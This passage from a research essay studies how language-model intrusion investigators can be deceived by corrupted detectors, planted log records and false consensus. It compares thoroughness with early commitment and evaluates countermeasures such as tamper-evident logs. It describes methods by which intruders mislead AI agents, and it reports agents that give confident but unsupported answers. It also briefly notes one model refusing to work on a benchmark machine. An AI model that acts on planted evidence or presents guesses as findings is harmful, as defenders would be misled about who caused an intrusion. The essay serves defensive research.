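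*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) found a clearer benefit from step-by-step reasoning. When 12 models were shown a wrong answer that seven other participants had supposedly all given, reasoning cut the share of trials in which they adopted it from 13.3% to 6.7%. Those models could often work out the answer for themselves, whereas Zhang's had only the detectors' reports to reason from.

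An instruction to verify can also cause both failures on the same question. *FutureBench* (2026) gave models questions with either a true or a false passage. Without the instruction, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 877 questions correctly whichever passage it was given. On 195 of these, adding the instruction made the model adopt the planted answer when the passage was false and abstain when it was true.

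### Testing the tools' claims against raw traffic

Zhang's remedy, Conflict-Aware Evidence Verification, gives the investigator an independent channel. Each detector first gets one vote, regardless of the confidence it reports. The conflict score is 1 minus the share of detectors whose reports fit the best-supported family, so it is 0.25 when three of four fit that family.

The method then compares the flow's raw measurements with up to 20,000 known flows from each family. For a flow x and a candidate family y, the trust score is

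T(x, y) = distance from x to the nearest known flow of any other family / distance from x to the nearest known flow of y.

A trust score above 1 means the flow is closer to y than to any other family. If the conflict score is no more than 0.25 and the trust score agrees with the vote, the method accepts the vote without calling a language model. Otherwise it passes the flow to either a fixed rule or a language model. The rule picks whichever of the two leading candidates has the higher trust score if that score exceeds 1, and otherwise abstains. The model receives the detectors' reports, estimates of their reliability and a description of the trust scores in words.

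| Method | Correct with one corrupted detector | With two | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B without verification | 64–72% | 29–34% | 7–8% |
| Verification with Qwen-7B | 100% | 91–92% | 87–88% |
| Verification with Llama-8B | 100% | 89–90% | 84% |
| Verification with the fixed rule | 100% | 100% | 80–83% |
| Raw-traffic comparison as a fifth voter | 100% | 86–87% | 53–54% |
| Raw-traffic comparison alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |

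The fixed rule never followed a false label. Verification followed false labels in at most 0.5% of flows with Qwen-7B and at most 8% with Llama-8B. Using the comparison to test the tools' claims worked better than counting it as one vote, because three corrupted detectors can outvote it.

The last row weakens the case for the whole method, because the comparison alone was right every time. The most accurate investigator in these conditions would have ignored both the detectors and the language model. Zhang acknowledges this and claims little for the model, which was less accurate than the fixed rule when two detectors were corrupted. The model helped when three were corrupted, because the rule abstained when the trust score supported neither of the leading candidates.

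The models also misread the check. Under an earlier, more elaborate version of the method, they followed the false label in 307 escalated flows, although the trust score favored the true family in every one. They cited the comparison as support for the wrong label in 88% of these cases. Zhang then revised the instructions to state the result as a category, such as "supported" or "not supported", and to make the model repeat it before giving a verdict. Accuracy rose to 100% for Qwen-7B and 94–100% for Llama-8B. Zhang treats the revision's benefit as a hypothesis because failures on the test flows had prompted the change.

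A separate experiment makes the explanation more plausible. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), language models checked fixed answers against a tool's output. They accepted false answers in all 90 trials with misleadingly worded output and in none with clearly worded output.

More evidence made the earlier version worse in another way. It estimated each detector's reliability partly from how often the detectors agreed, so two detectors that were consistently wrong in the same way looked almost perfectly reliable. The true family then remained among the two candidates in only 60% of cases, compared with 99.5% when every detector was weighted equally. In the other 40%, a later check could not confirm the true family because it had already been discarded.

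Zhang next made the independent channel unreliable by giving 5–30% of the known flows the wrong family label, which lowered the comparison's own accuracy to between 90% and 59%. With at most one corrupted detector, the verification method's accuracy fell along with the comparison's, and the method sometimes overruled four correct detectors. Using the comparison as a fifth voter kept accuracy at 98% or more, because the uncorrupted detectors could outvote it. With three corrupted detectors, however, verification with a language model was 81–52% accurate, compared with 27–7% for the extra voter. The better design therefore depends on how many detectors the intruder controls, which the defender usually doesn't know.

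The faulty channel also produced both kinds of failure. When the comparison was wrong, the fixed rule abstained on 87–92% of flows, while Qwen-7B accepted the wrong result and was correct on at most 4% of them.

An intruder can also slow verification by corrupting detectors. The method called the language model for 0.7% of clean test flows, 54% of flows with one corrupted detector, and all flows with two or more. Each call took 3.4 seconds on a laptop, compared with 2.3 seconds for the unverified model. The channel is also not independent of an intruder who changes the traffic itself, because most of the detectors and the comparison use the same raw measurements.

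### Number and agreement changed together

Zhang's corrupted detectors always agreed with one another, so a single false report created a conflict and three created a false consensus. Because the number of false reports and the kind of deception changed together, we can't tell from the results which one turned abstention into following the false reports. Zhang did not run the condition that would separate them, in which three corrupted detectors contradict one another. In the worked case, whether the investigator ended up undecided or falsely certain depended only on whether the false reports agreed.

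The false label was also usually the same. It was "benign" for 175 of the 210 flows in each condition, because five of the six families are attacks. The follow rate therefore mostly measures how willing a model is to call an attack harmless. A cautious model might abstain to avoid doing that and still accept a false report that names the wrong attacker.

A label is also much simpler than a planted story. Unlike the revised false evidence in MisBelief, it has no details to check and no motive or sequence of events to make it coherent. The models saw one table and answered once, so the experiment could measure paralysis only as abstention, not as wasted queries or lost hours.

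Zhang reports knowing of no earlier work that measured how language models resolve conflicts among several corrupted tools. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) had already included conflicting evidence from several tools in a benchmark for agents, but it scores the final answer by exact match, which does not distinguish an abstention from a false verdict.

### What larger models do with false claims

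Zhang tested no frontier model from late 2026, and results from small models may not carry over. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) tested when model investigators should close a case. Qwen3.5-9B overstated its findings in 81% of cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 55% and GPT-6 Sol in 5%. But greater capability does not always help. In *When the Tool Decides* (2026), agents adopted nearly all of a machine-learning tool's output, and stronger models adopted even more of it.

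A single false source can persuade a large model if nothing contradicts it. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) rewrote web search results to include a plausible wrong answer. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted it in about half of the cases. They also adopted it on 33–40% of the questions they had answered correctly without searching. Zhang's models followed a lone corrupted detector in at most 2% of cases, probably because three other detectors could contradict it. But the models and tasks were very different, so the gap can't be attributed to the other detectors alone.

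Some models move from abstention to acceptance as agreeing claims accumulate. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) asked models whether reports about invented people were true, with "unsure" as an option. For false reports, Gemini Pro's answers changed as follows:

| Evidence for the false claim | "True" | "Unsure" |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 11% | 89% |
| Three copies of it | 59% | 41% |
| Three differently worded reports | 100% | 0% |

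When a note described where the reports came from, Gemini Pro answered "unsure" every time. This is the same shift from paralysis to persuasion that Zhang found, but in a different model and with sentences instead of labels. The added reports again all agreed, so the number of reports and their level of agreement still changed together.

The number of documents mattered much less when they were longer. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, gave research agents between one and five documents that supported the same false conclusion. The agents adopted it in 54.7% of reports with one document, 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. The rate for Gemini Deep Research, however, rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three. Adding documents may generally have had little effect because one detailed document already supplies most of what a story needs, whereas a bare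 label needs support from other labels.

Current frontier models also respond to a false consensus, but only when its answer is plausible. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to choose a word to complete a sentence. They then told the models that other participants had all chosen the less favoured word. If the model sometimes wrote that word unprompted, the word's share of the answers rose by 22 percentage points with one other participant and by 49 with ten. Most of the increase came with the first five. For a word with a very different meaning, the share did not change. The other participants never disagreed with one another.

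Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, also recorded both failures. Five agents running on the same model each saw part of a story about an object that moved between containers, and had to work out together where it ended up. A majority of the honest agents reached the right answer in 72.5% of runs without a liar and in 14.2% of runs with one. About half of the failures with a liar ended without a consensus, and in the rest the majority accepted the lie. Over the course of the discussion, the share of runs with the false answer rose by 15.8 percentage points, mainly at the expense of uncertainty. Daniel and Herbig expected the opposite shift.

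Yan and colleagues also found that the form of a lie affected the kind of failure. In their tests with GPT-5.5, the liar did the most damage by claiming that the object had been moved an extra time. A liar who claimed to have watched for longer than he had mostly prevented a consensus. Both lies came from one agent and supported the same false location, so the number of false sources can't explain the difference. Neither lie gave the group several competing false accounts, though.

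*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) studied a similar question by training models on data that contained both correct and false answers. The models did not learn to prefer the truth in any condition where the false answers followed one coherent rule. This is only an analogy, because planted evidence reaches a model after training.

### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have tested one investigator on the same number of planted items both when the items agree and when they conflict. Solomon Asch's experiments on human conformity in the 1950s are a precedent. They found that a group's size and its unanimity both affected how many people conformed to a wrong answer, as *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) notes.

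The items themselves must not differ between the arms of the experiment, or one arm might simply contain more convincing forgeries. In the case of the 3,000 downloaded files, suppose the true explanation is a stolen password. The experimenters could prepare three items that point to a faulty backup job (A1 to A3), three that point to a careless contractor (B1 to B3) and three that point to a dishonest engineer (C1 to C3). Each investigation would contain three of the nine:

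| Version | Items agree | Items conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, A2, A3 | A1, B2, C3 |
| 2 | B1, B2, B3 | A2, B3, C1 |
| 3 | C1, C2, C3 | A3, B1, C2 |

Across the three versions, every item appears once in each arm, so the arms contain the same evidence and differ only in how it is arranged.

Two control arms would help with interpretation, one using untouched cases as the baseline for the follow rate and the other withholding the case evidence altogether. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that persistently misleading tool output can leave an agent worse off than an agent with no evidence for its task, and a comparison with clean cases alone would not reveal such an effect.

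The experimenters should record accuracy, follow rate and abstention separately, along with the number of tokens used and the time to a verdict. In the conflicting arm, they need to count the verdicts for each of the three false explanations. It would also help to ask the investigator how probable each explanation is, which would show whether it abstained despite being nearly certain of one or because it was undecided.

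They could then remove the planted items from the agreeing arm, first one at a time and then all together. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) reports a similar test on agents that had accepted a repeated false claim about a colleague's travel plans. With the full conversation, 58% of their answers were false. Removing the most influential message lowered this to 50%, while removing all the repeated claims lowered it to 2%. If planted evidence works the same way, an investigator that discovers one forgery in an agreeing set may still reach the false verdict.

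The number of cases depends on the size of the difference the experiment should detect. For two error rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, a test at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power needs about

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases per arm. Power is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Error rates of 50% and 30% require 93 cases per arm, and 50% and 40% would require nearly 390. These have to be different intrusions, since repeating one case 93 times would show only how much the model's answers vary on that case. Running every intrusion in both arms would usually reduce the number needed. "Error" here should mean a wrong verdict, not an abstention.

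Zhang's test could be adapted into a first version with little work, because the code is available. For each attack flow, one corrupted detector could report "benign" and two others could each report a different wrong attack, while the fourth, uncorrupted detector reports the true one. The isolation forest would have to be the detector that reports "benign", since it can't name an attack. If the models count agreeing tools, they should abstain on nearly all of these flows, because no two detectors would agree. The original prompts were only about 300 tokens long, so running the same comparison on a current frontier model would cost little.

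## What thoroughness and the preference for one coherent account change

Zhang's models read one table and answered once. An investigator with query tools also decides how long to search and when to settle on an explanation, and both decisions affect what a deception can achieve. Thoroughness is how many records an investigator checks before its verdict, and how many separate sources they come from. A preference for one coherent account is a tendency to settle early on the explanation that fits best so far and give contradicting records too little weight. An investigator can have both traits, for instance if it runs a hundred queries that all follow up its first guess.

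### How much current investigators find

Three benchmarks from 2026 measure how well language models investigate intrusions. None of them describes planted evidence that supports a false explanation, so they show how thorough the investigators are but not how well thoroughness protects them from deception.

Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026), in *SIR-Bench*, tested an agent from their own employer, Amazon Web Services. They replayed variations of 129 past incident patterns in cloud accounts, producing 794 cases. Of these, 475 were real attacks and 319 were harmless activity that looked like an attack. The agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms, although the breakdown by type of attack implies a rejection rate of about 69%. Experienced human analysts recognise 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms, according to operational data from other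 cases.

An agent can reach the right verdict by merely rephrasing the alert, which Begimher and colleagues call "alert parroting". To detect this, security engineers listed the facts that a good investigation of each case should uncover beyond the alert. The agent reportedly found 41.9% of these facts. The overall figure is probably lower, because 41.9% is also the result for the best of the four attack types, and the other three range from 18.0% to 35.7%. Weighting the four types by number of attacks gives about 34%.

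The agent therefore recognised nearly every attack but missed most of the evidence about it. This may do little harm to the verdict when all the records are genuine. But a planted story only has to agree with the records the investigator examines, and the records that contradict it may be among those left unexamined.

In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models a copy of the disk from each of ten compromised cloud machines, along with a security product's alerts. Only 30–40% of the intruder's actions had triggered alerts. The rest left traces that set off no alert, such as changed configuration files. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall detection score, 79.0%, but that score covers only nine machines because the model refused to work on the tenth. No model found and fixed everything on any machine.

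The models scored 75.4% on average for detecting malicious files, processes and network addresses, but 58.8% for persistence mechanisms, which are hidden ways for an intruder's software to survive a restart or a clean-up. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' tendency to follow the alerts and rarely scan the rest of the disk.

Some of this is easy to correct. When Wang and colleagues gave Opus 4.7 a written routine based on how human responders work, its detection score for persistence mechanisms rose from 68% to 88%. But the same routine lowered GLM-5.1's detection scores on two machines by 11 and 12 points, probably because the model stopped after covering the categories the routine listed. A fixed routine may also help an intruder who knows it, since they can plant records where the investigator will look and leave the real traces elsewhere.

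The intruders in these tests did try to deceive the investigator by clearing login records, disguising a cryptocurrency miner as part of a database, and forging the miner's timestamp. In Bell and Whaley's terms, they mostly masked and repackaged real things, which hid the intrusion but didn't make another explanation look right.

Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, introduced AuditBench, a benchmark of 51 sets of operating-system logs. They state that it does not test attacks designed to evade language models. The five models they tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer current. The models read each log in consecutive pieces and could not run queries. In the part of the benchmark that uses a public military research dataset, every model recognised all five attacks in the alert-triage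 task. But GPT-5 flagged 12 of 145 harmless pieces as malicious, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116.

Reading more therefore raises the chance of a false alarm even if nobody plants anything. If errors are independent, GPT-5's false-alarm rate of 8.3% per piece implies a 65% chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless log of 12 pieces.

Both Amazon's agent and the models in AuditBench erred mostly towards suspicion. By Magruder's principle, an intruder would therefore find it easier to get the wrong person blamed than to make an intrusion look like routine work. In the case of the 3,000 downloaded files, planted evidence against the engineer would be more likely to mislead the investigator than planted evidence of a backup job. Neither benchmark tests this directly.

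### Jones' dilemma

Jones' dilemma gives a reason to expect thoroughness to help, since each additional source that the deceiver can't manipulate might contradict the false story. Suppose the sources are independent and each has a 30% chance of contradicting it. The probability that none does is 0.7² = 0.49 with two sources and 0.7⁵ = 0.17 with five.

The deceiver must either leave a channel alone and risk a contradiction, or tamper with it and risk leaving new traces. The forged header in Olympic Destroyer left such a trace.

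The number of queries matters less than where they go. An investigator that sends 100 queries to a server under the intruder's control may never see a contradiction. Suppose instead that all 100 queries go to independent channels, and each has a 2% chance of returning a record that contradicts the false story. The probability of finding at least one such record is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87.

Finding the record is not enough if the investigator explains it away. If it gives a contradicting record its due weight only 30% of the time, each query has a 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 chance of changing its mind. The probability that any of the 100 queries does so is

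1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰ = 0.45.

The investigator would need about 336 queries to get back to 0.87. Doubling the number of queries would raise the probability from 0.45 to 0.70, and doubling the share of contradictions that it heeds would have almost the same effect.

This calculation assumes that the investigator judges each contradicting record independently. It may instead decide once per case, taking every contradiction into account in 30% of cases and dismissing them all in the other 70%. The probability that 100 queries change its conclusion is then only 0.3 × 0.87 = 0.26, and no number of queries can raise it above 0.30. Early commitment to one account would probably fit this second assumption better, because the account that led the model to dismiss one record stays in its context when it reads the next.

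### How searching adds false support

A longer search also turns up more planted records. Suppose 5% of queries return a planted record that makes the false story nine times as likely, and 2% return an honest record that makes the true story 20 times as likely. An investigator that starts with even odds and runs 100 queries will find, on average, five planted records and two honest ones. If it treats them all as independent, the odds in favour of the false story are

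9⁵ / 20² = 59,049 / 400, or about 148 to 1.

After 200 queries with the same proportions, the odds favour the false story by 148², or nearly 22,000, to 1. An investigator that recognised the planted records as the work of one author would count them as a single item. It would favour the true story by 44 to 1 after 100 queries and by about 18,000 to 1 after 200. The two investigators differ only in how they count the planted records, and that determines whether more searching leads them towards the true story or away from it.

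Some of the false support may come from records that nobody forged, such as the real version number that an AIOps agent added to an attacker's false diagnosis. Names are another source of false support. Anand and colleagues examined 19 false alarms that at least four of their five models had raised. In 18 of them, the models' explanations relied heavily on the names of files, scripts or scheduled tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, treated a harmless task called "clear_logs" as its most damning evidence. Anyone who can create a file can usually choose its name, so an intruder could exploit this reliance on names without understanding much about the system.

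Rereading the same log in another format would often have corrected such errors in AuditBench. Anand and colleagues gave the models some of the logs in both their original format and a condensed one, and only one of 75 false alarms appeared with both. But these false alarms were the models' own misreadings of honest records, and such misreadings vary from one reading to the next. A planted record would have the same content in either format, so a second reading would be less likely to remove its effect.

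### Whether agents settle too early

Papers differ on how readily diagnostic agents give up a first explanation. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), on a system for diagnosing faults in heavy-vehicle software, states that agents tend to stop at the first explanation that fits, but it takes this claim from earlier work and does not measure the tendency. *SoK* (2025), a review of security agents, reports that modern ones propose a cause, test it and revise it if the test contradicts it. Both may be right, because the review rates the agents' designs, and an agent designed to revise its explanation may still seldom do so.

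Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, come closer to measuring the tendency, though on general-knowledge questions. They had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions ten times each, using tools to search for and retrieve documents. Of the 94 questions with enough data, the agent answered 62 correctly in at least 80% of runs. On another 21, it was wrong in at least 80% of runs and gave the same answer in most of them. The remaining 11 had mixed results. The agent was therefore wrong on about a quarter of the questions it answered consistently. The count of 21 may be too high, because a more lenient scoring rule put the standard agent's accuracy on 100 such questions at 92.3%.

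Mehta and Datta also compared the model's internal activations at the fourth step of each of the ten runs. More similar activations went with more uniform behaviour, but similarity did not distinguish the stable wrong answers from the correct ones. It averaged 0.93 for the wrong answers and 0.90 for the correct ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They conclude that their measure can detect whether the agent has settled, but not whether it settled too early.

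Much of the similarity between runs came from the agent retrieving the same documents. Planted evidence stays in place across runs, so if an investigator blames the engineer in all ten runs, it may be only because it read the same forged records each time.

In a further test, Mehta and Datta told the agent partway through to commit to one strategy. The number of steps it took then varied 28% less between runs than after a neutral instruction of the same length. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction to commit and 90.2% with the neutral one. In the probability model, a preference for the leading account improved the result when nobody had planted evidence, but this experiment showed no sign of that benefit. However, an instruction to commit to a strategy is a weaker intervention than a built-in preference for one explanation.

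AuditBench suggests that models reading security logs may also look for a connected story. In 17 of the 19 shared false alarms, the models' explanations relied on the sequence of events. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, described a series of harmless programs starting one another as an "execution chain" typical of password theft. This is weak evidence of a preference for coherence, because real attacks also consist of connected steps and a good analyst would look for them. Four of the 19 cases were also hard to classify without knowing more about the organisation.

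No published study seems to have measured how often intrusion investigators settle early or explain away contradictions. We infer that they do from other tasks, including fault diagnoses in which Riddell and colleagues saw models fix on one hypothesis too early. A simple test would be to give an investigator the same records in different orders, with a contradicting record near the beginning in one version and near the end in another. Under Bayes' rule, the order should not affect the verdict. If the verdict varied more between orders than between identical runs, the investigator would be giving too much weight to what it read at a particular stage.

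### Correct answers without the evidence for them

A related habit is to fill a gap in the evidence with whatever fits best. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, measured this habit using the logs of AI agents doing tasks in a simulated bank. In one case, an agent read a bill and paid the account number printed on it. Its log listed "in-3" as the basis for the payment, and a separate table recorded which document "in-3" referred to.

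Yun and colleagues asked two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which document the agent had cited. In 28 of their 64 cases, nobody could know this without the table. When the researchers withheld it, the only justified answer was that the evidence didn't settle the question. Luna gave that answer in 7 of the 28 cases and Sonnet in 2. In the other cases they named a source anyway:

| Model | Table | Justified abstentions | Supported answers | Unsupported answers | Unsupported answers that happened to be right |
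|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Withheld | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Supplied | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet | Withheld | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Supplied | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |

(Luna made two errors of other kinds when it had the table.)

Sonnet without the table would score 22 out of 28 (79%) on final answers alone, but 2 out of 28 (7%) on whether the evidence justified them. It correctly listed every earlier record that contained the account number or other value in question. Its error was treating a plausible link as a recorded one. A short program that matched text and looked up labels gave the justified answer in every case.

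The two models also gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases, so agreement between different models does not prove that either had evidence for its answer.

The same gap could easily occur with the downloaded files. One log might show that session 4471 fetched the files, and another that the engineer's laptop signed in at about the same time. Unless some record ties the session to the laptop, it is a guess that the laptop fetched them. When no one is trying to deceive the investigator, such guesses are often right, because the obvious link is usually the true one. But the obvious link is false if an intruder uses a stolen password while the engineer is working. If Sonnet behaved the same way with intrusion logs, guesses like its 22 lucky ones would then be wrong.

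It remains uncertain whether an investigator would behave the same way. The models read prepared extracts and could not ask for the missing table, whereas an investigator might query for it. Yun and colleagues also ran both models with reasoning switched off, and the models might abstain more often with it on. But step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects with Zhang's corrupted detectors.

### The two traits against the two deceptions

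The table below shows how each trait should affect each kind of deception. These effects are inferences from the results above and the probability model, since nobody seems to have tested the four combinations on an intrusion investigator.

| Trait | Ambiguity-increasing deception | Misleading deception |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | Rules out the false accounts if the search reaches independent channels. Otherwise it delays the verdict and uses up the budget. | Exposes the false account if the search reaches independent channels and the investigator heeds what it finds there. Otherwise it adds false support. |
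| Preference for one account | Ends the indecision, but with an arbitrary answer unless honest evidence puts the true account ahead. | Brings the false verdict sooner and weakens the records that contradict it. |

The arbitrary answer can pass for success. In the worked case with one planted item for each false route, all four entry routes have a probability of 0.25. An investigator that must give a single account will perhaps choose the route it examined first, and it will be right one time in four. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would rate it above an investigator that always escalates, which would score zero.

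The company would see it differently. At the costs that justified the threshold of 0.9, a wrong action loses nine times as much as a right one gains. The average result of an arbitrary choice, in units of that gain, is

0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 9 = −6.5,

compared with zero for escalating, if the delay costs nothing. Choosing arbitrarily would pay only if a right action gained more than three times what a wrong one lost. Some of the premature containments in OpenSec may have been choices of this kind, though the experiment can't show it.

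A strong preference for one coherent account also makes it easy to turn ambiguity into misdirection. Suppose the intruder makes the item that points to the web server twice as convincing as the others. The weights are then 9:18:9:9, and an unbiased investigator gives the web server a probability of 0.40 and escalates. An investigator whose preference is strong enough to raise all the odds to the fifth power gives it 0.91 and shuts the server down. The same investigator would act correctly if the extra factor of two came instead from an honest record in favour of the stolen password, so the outcome depends on who supplies a small piece of evidence.

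The worked case can also show how the two traits combine. In the model, thoroughness is the number of independent records the investigator finds, each favouring the true route by a factor of 20. The preference for one coherent account again squares the odds. The investigator acts once a route reaches a probability of 0.9.

| Independent records found | Items spread, no preference | Items spread, with preference | Items piled, no preference | Items piled, with preference |
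|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Escalates | Escalates | Acts wrongly | Acts wrongly |
| One | Escalates | Acts correctly | Escalates | Acts wrongly |
| Two | Acts correctly | Acts correctly | Escalates | Acts correctly |

Against the spread items, an investigator with the preference needs one fewer record. Against the piled items, the preference does harm after one independent record, as before, but after two it raises the probability of the true route from 0.83 to 0.96, which is enough for the investigator to act correctly. On these numbers, a preference for one account is dangerous mainly in an investigator that does not search far enough.

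The preference also affects how far the investigator searches. Suppose it has found only two of the piled items and no independent record. Without the preference, it gives the web server a probability of 0.88 and keeps looking. If it then finds an independent record, the stolen password becomes the most likely explanation, at 0.68. With the preference, which here has the same effect as finding the third forged item, it gives the web server 0.99, acts at once and never sees that record.

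Even an investigator without the preference passes the threshold once it has found all three items, reaching 0.985. The last two rows of the table therefore apply to the piled items only if the investigator keeps searching after it seems certain. Current investigators may not do this reliably. Wang and colleagues' models rarely looked beyond the alerts, and Amazon's agent missed more than half of the facts its engineers expected it to find.

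## Countermeasures and which kind of deception each one answers

A company using a commercial model can control which records the model receives, which tests it must run and what it may do before a human reviews the case, but can't easily change how it weighs evidence. Most countermeasures that use these controls work better against one kind of deception than the other, and some that protect against a false story make it easier for a deceiver to leave the investigator undecided.

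### Tamper-evident records

The logging system that He and Yu (2026) describe in *Agent-Native Telemetry* exposes an intruder's changes to stored logs. The program that produces the records groups them into batches of 256 and computes a hash of each batch, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the batch changes. It adds the previous batch's hash and signs the result with a secret key. This links the batches in a chain, so altering, removing or reordering a stored record breaks a signature or a link. A separate service regularly saves the latest position in the chain elsewhere, so an intruder can't cut off the end unnoticed.

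When an investigator queries a time range, a verifier checks that part of the chain and labels the result as complete, truncated, tampered with or containing a gap. The signatures and saved positions add about 0.67 bytes to records that average 18 bytes. The company also has to adapt its own software to produce records in the new format, which is a larger burden than the added storage.

He and Yu altered stored records in 500 trials, and the system detected every alteration. This is expected from the mathematics of hashes and signatures, so the result mainly shows that the software works as designed. An intruder could still delete the newest records unnoticed, because the system saves its position only once every 1,024 records.

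The label "complete" also helps against ambiguity-increasing deception, because it makes an empty result informative. If the backup server's complete records show no job at 02:14, the investigator can rule out the faulty backup job. In one test, He and Yu ran 60 queries about whether a healthy service had failed while a neighbouring one was faulty. The agents wrongly blamed the healthy service in 26.7% of cases with ordinary logs, and never with the new system. Nobody had planted evidence in this test, though, and the label covers only events that the company's software records.

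A record can pass all these checks and still describe an event that the intruder staged, such as a sign-in with the engineer's stolen password. The signature proves only that the service wrote the record and that nobody has changed it since. He and Yu also exclude compromised machines and stolen signing keys from their guarantee, because an intruder who controls the machine that produces the records can make it sign false ones.

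In the worked case with four entry routes, suppose two of the three planted items are edits to stored logs and the third is a staged event. Tamper-evident records would eliminate the two edits and leave weights of 9:9:1:1, whether the intruder had spread the items across the false routes or pointed them all at the web server. The password and one false route would each have a probability of 0.45. If all three items were staged events, tamper-evident records would not change the weights, and the investigator might trust the items more because their signatures were valid.

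True statements alone can mislead a model. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) used a model to arrange truthful material about six news events into series of posts. Each series suggested an unsupported claim without stating it as fact. One placed a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, near the start of the attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo and later reported his death. The model that read it concluded that he was the first victim. Twelve of 14 models accepted such claims more than 65% of the time, and a majority vote of five agents still accepted over half of the claims. An intruder has less control than the researchers did over what an investigator reads, but could stage a series of real events with a similar effect.

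### Comparing logs, metrics and traces

A staged or invented event may look right in the logs but not in other telemetry. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that run networks and IT systems, propose a simple test. The telemetry is consistent if

d(φₘ, φₜ, φₗ) ≤ δ,

where φₘ, φₜ and φₗ summarise the same activity as it appears in the metrics, traces and logs, and d measures how much they disagree. The company sets the tolerance δ on clean data beforehand. If the disagreement exceeds it, the agent must look for further confirmation or lose some of its authority to act.

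Suppose a forged log entry attributes the 3,000 downloaded files, totaling 12 gigabytes, to a backup job, but the backup server's network metrics show that it received nothing at the time. If the discrepancy d is the largest difference between sources divided by the largest value, then d = (12 − 0)/12 = 1, far above a tolerance of 0.1, and the intruder would have to forge the metrics as well. But if the intruder takes over the backup server and copies the files through it, the logs, metrics and traces all show a 12-gigabyte transfer to that server, so d is 0 and the false explanation passes the test. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that correlated sources may agree and still be wrong, and they report no experiment with the test.

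Sources can disagree even when nobody has tampered with them. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), another survey, notes that they differ in delay and sampling, and that some evidence arrives only after the decision. For example, a tracing system that keeps one request in 100 would show about 30 of the 3,000 downloads. Tolerating larger disagreements prevents some of these false alarms but also lets an intruder falsify more without raising an alarm.

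The test could also make ambiguity-increasing deception easier, because an intruder can trigger more checks by altering a single source. One small model abstained on most disagreements among uncorrupted detectors, and Zhang estimates that an investigator like it would pass about 2,400 easily settled flows to human analysts every day. The test should therefore also report which source disagrees with the others and which sources the intruder could have written to, to give the investigator some basis for settling the disagreement.

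### Keeping several explanations open

One countermeasure to misleading deception is to make the investigator keep a list of possible explanations and report none until it has run a discriminating test, a query whose result depends on which explanation is true. If the main suspects are the engineer and a password thief, the investigator could check whether the session came from the engineer's laptop.

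Bilal and colleagues propose scoring each step of an investigation by its gain minus the resources it uses, with a penalty for breaking policy. One way to measure the gain is the reduction in entropy. Among eight equally likely explanations, a query that can only confirm or exclude one of them gains 0.54 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for a query that splits them evenly. If the investigator can exclude the planted explanations only one at a time, the rule against early verdicts helps the intruder.

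The investigator therefore needs a stopping rule. Before each query, it estimates how much the next few queries would improve its decision, and it hands the case over if the improvement is worth less than the queries and the delay. At the costs in the worked case, and counting the gain from a right action as 1 unit, acting on a route with probability p gains on average

p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9.

When the items are spread and one independent record favours the password, p is 0.87 and the investigator escalates. A second such record would raise p to 0.993 and make acting worth 0.926 units. A query for one succeeds with probability 0.876, so the query is worth 0.876 × 0.926 = 0.81 units. A query that can only confirm or exclude the infected software update is worth 0.13 units, which may not justify the delay.

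The rule has to account for more than the next query. Before any independent record arrives, each route has a probability of 0.25, and one record would raise the password route's probability only to 0.87, still too low to act on. An investigator that considered only the next query would therefore value it at zero and give up, which is what an ambiguity-increasing deceiver wants. A plan to look for two records is worth 0.23 units before any penalty for queries. It takes 1.29 queries on average, because the investigator runs the second only if the first succeeds, so the plan is worthwhile if the penalty per query is less than 0.18 units.

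The rule fails against a false story because it uses the investigator's own probabilities. With all three items placed on the web server, the investigator believes that acting at once is worth 0.85 units and that checking for the independent record first would add only 0.06. If making the query subtracted 0.1 units, the investigator would skip the test that could prevent its mistake. The procedure must therefore also require at least one discriminating test on an independent channel before any action that is hard to undo, regardless of the test's calculated value.

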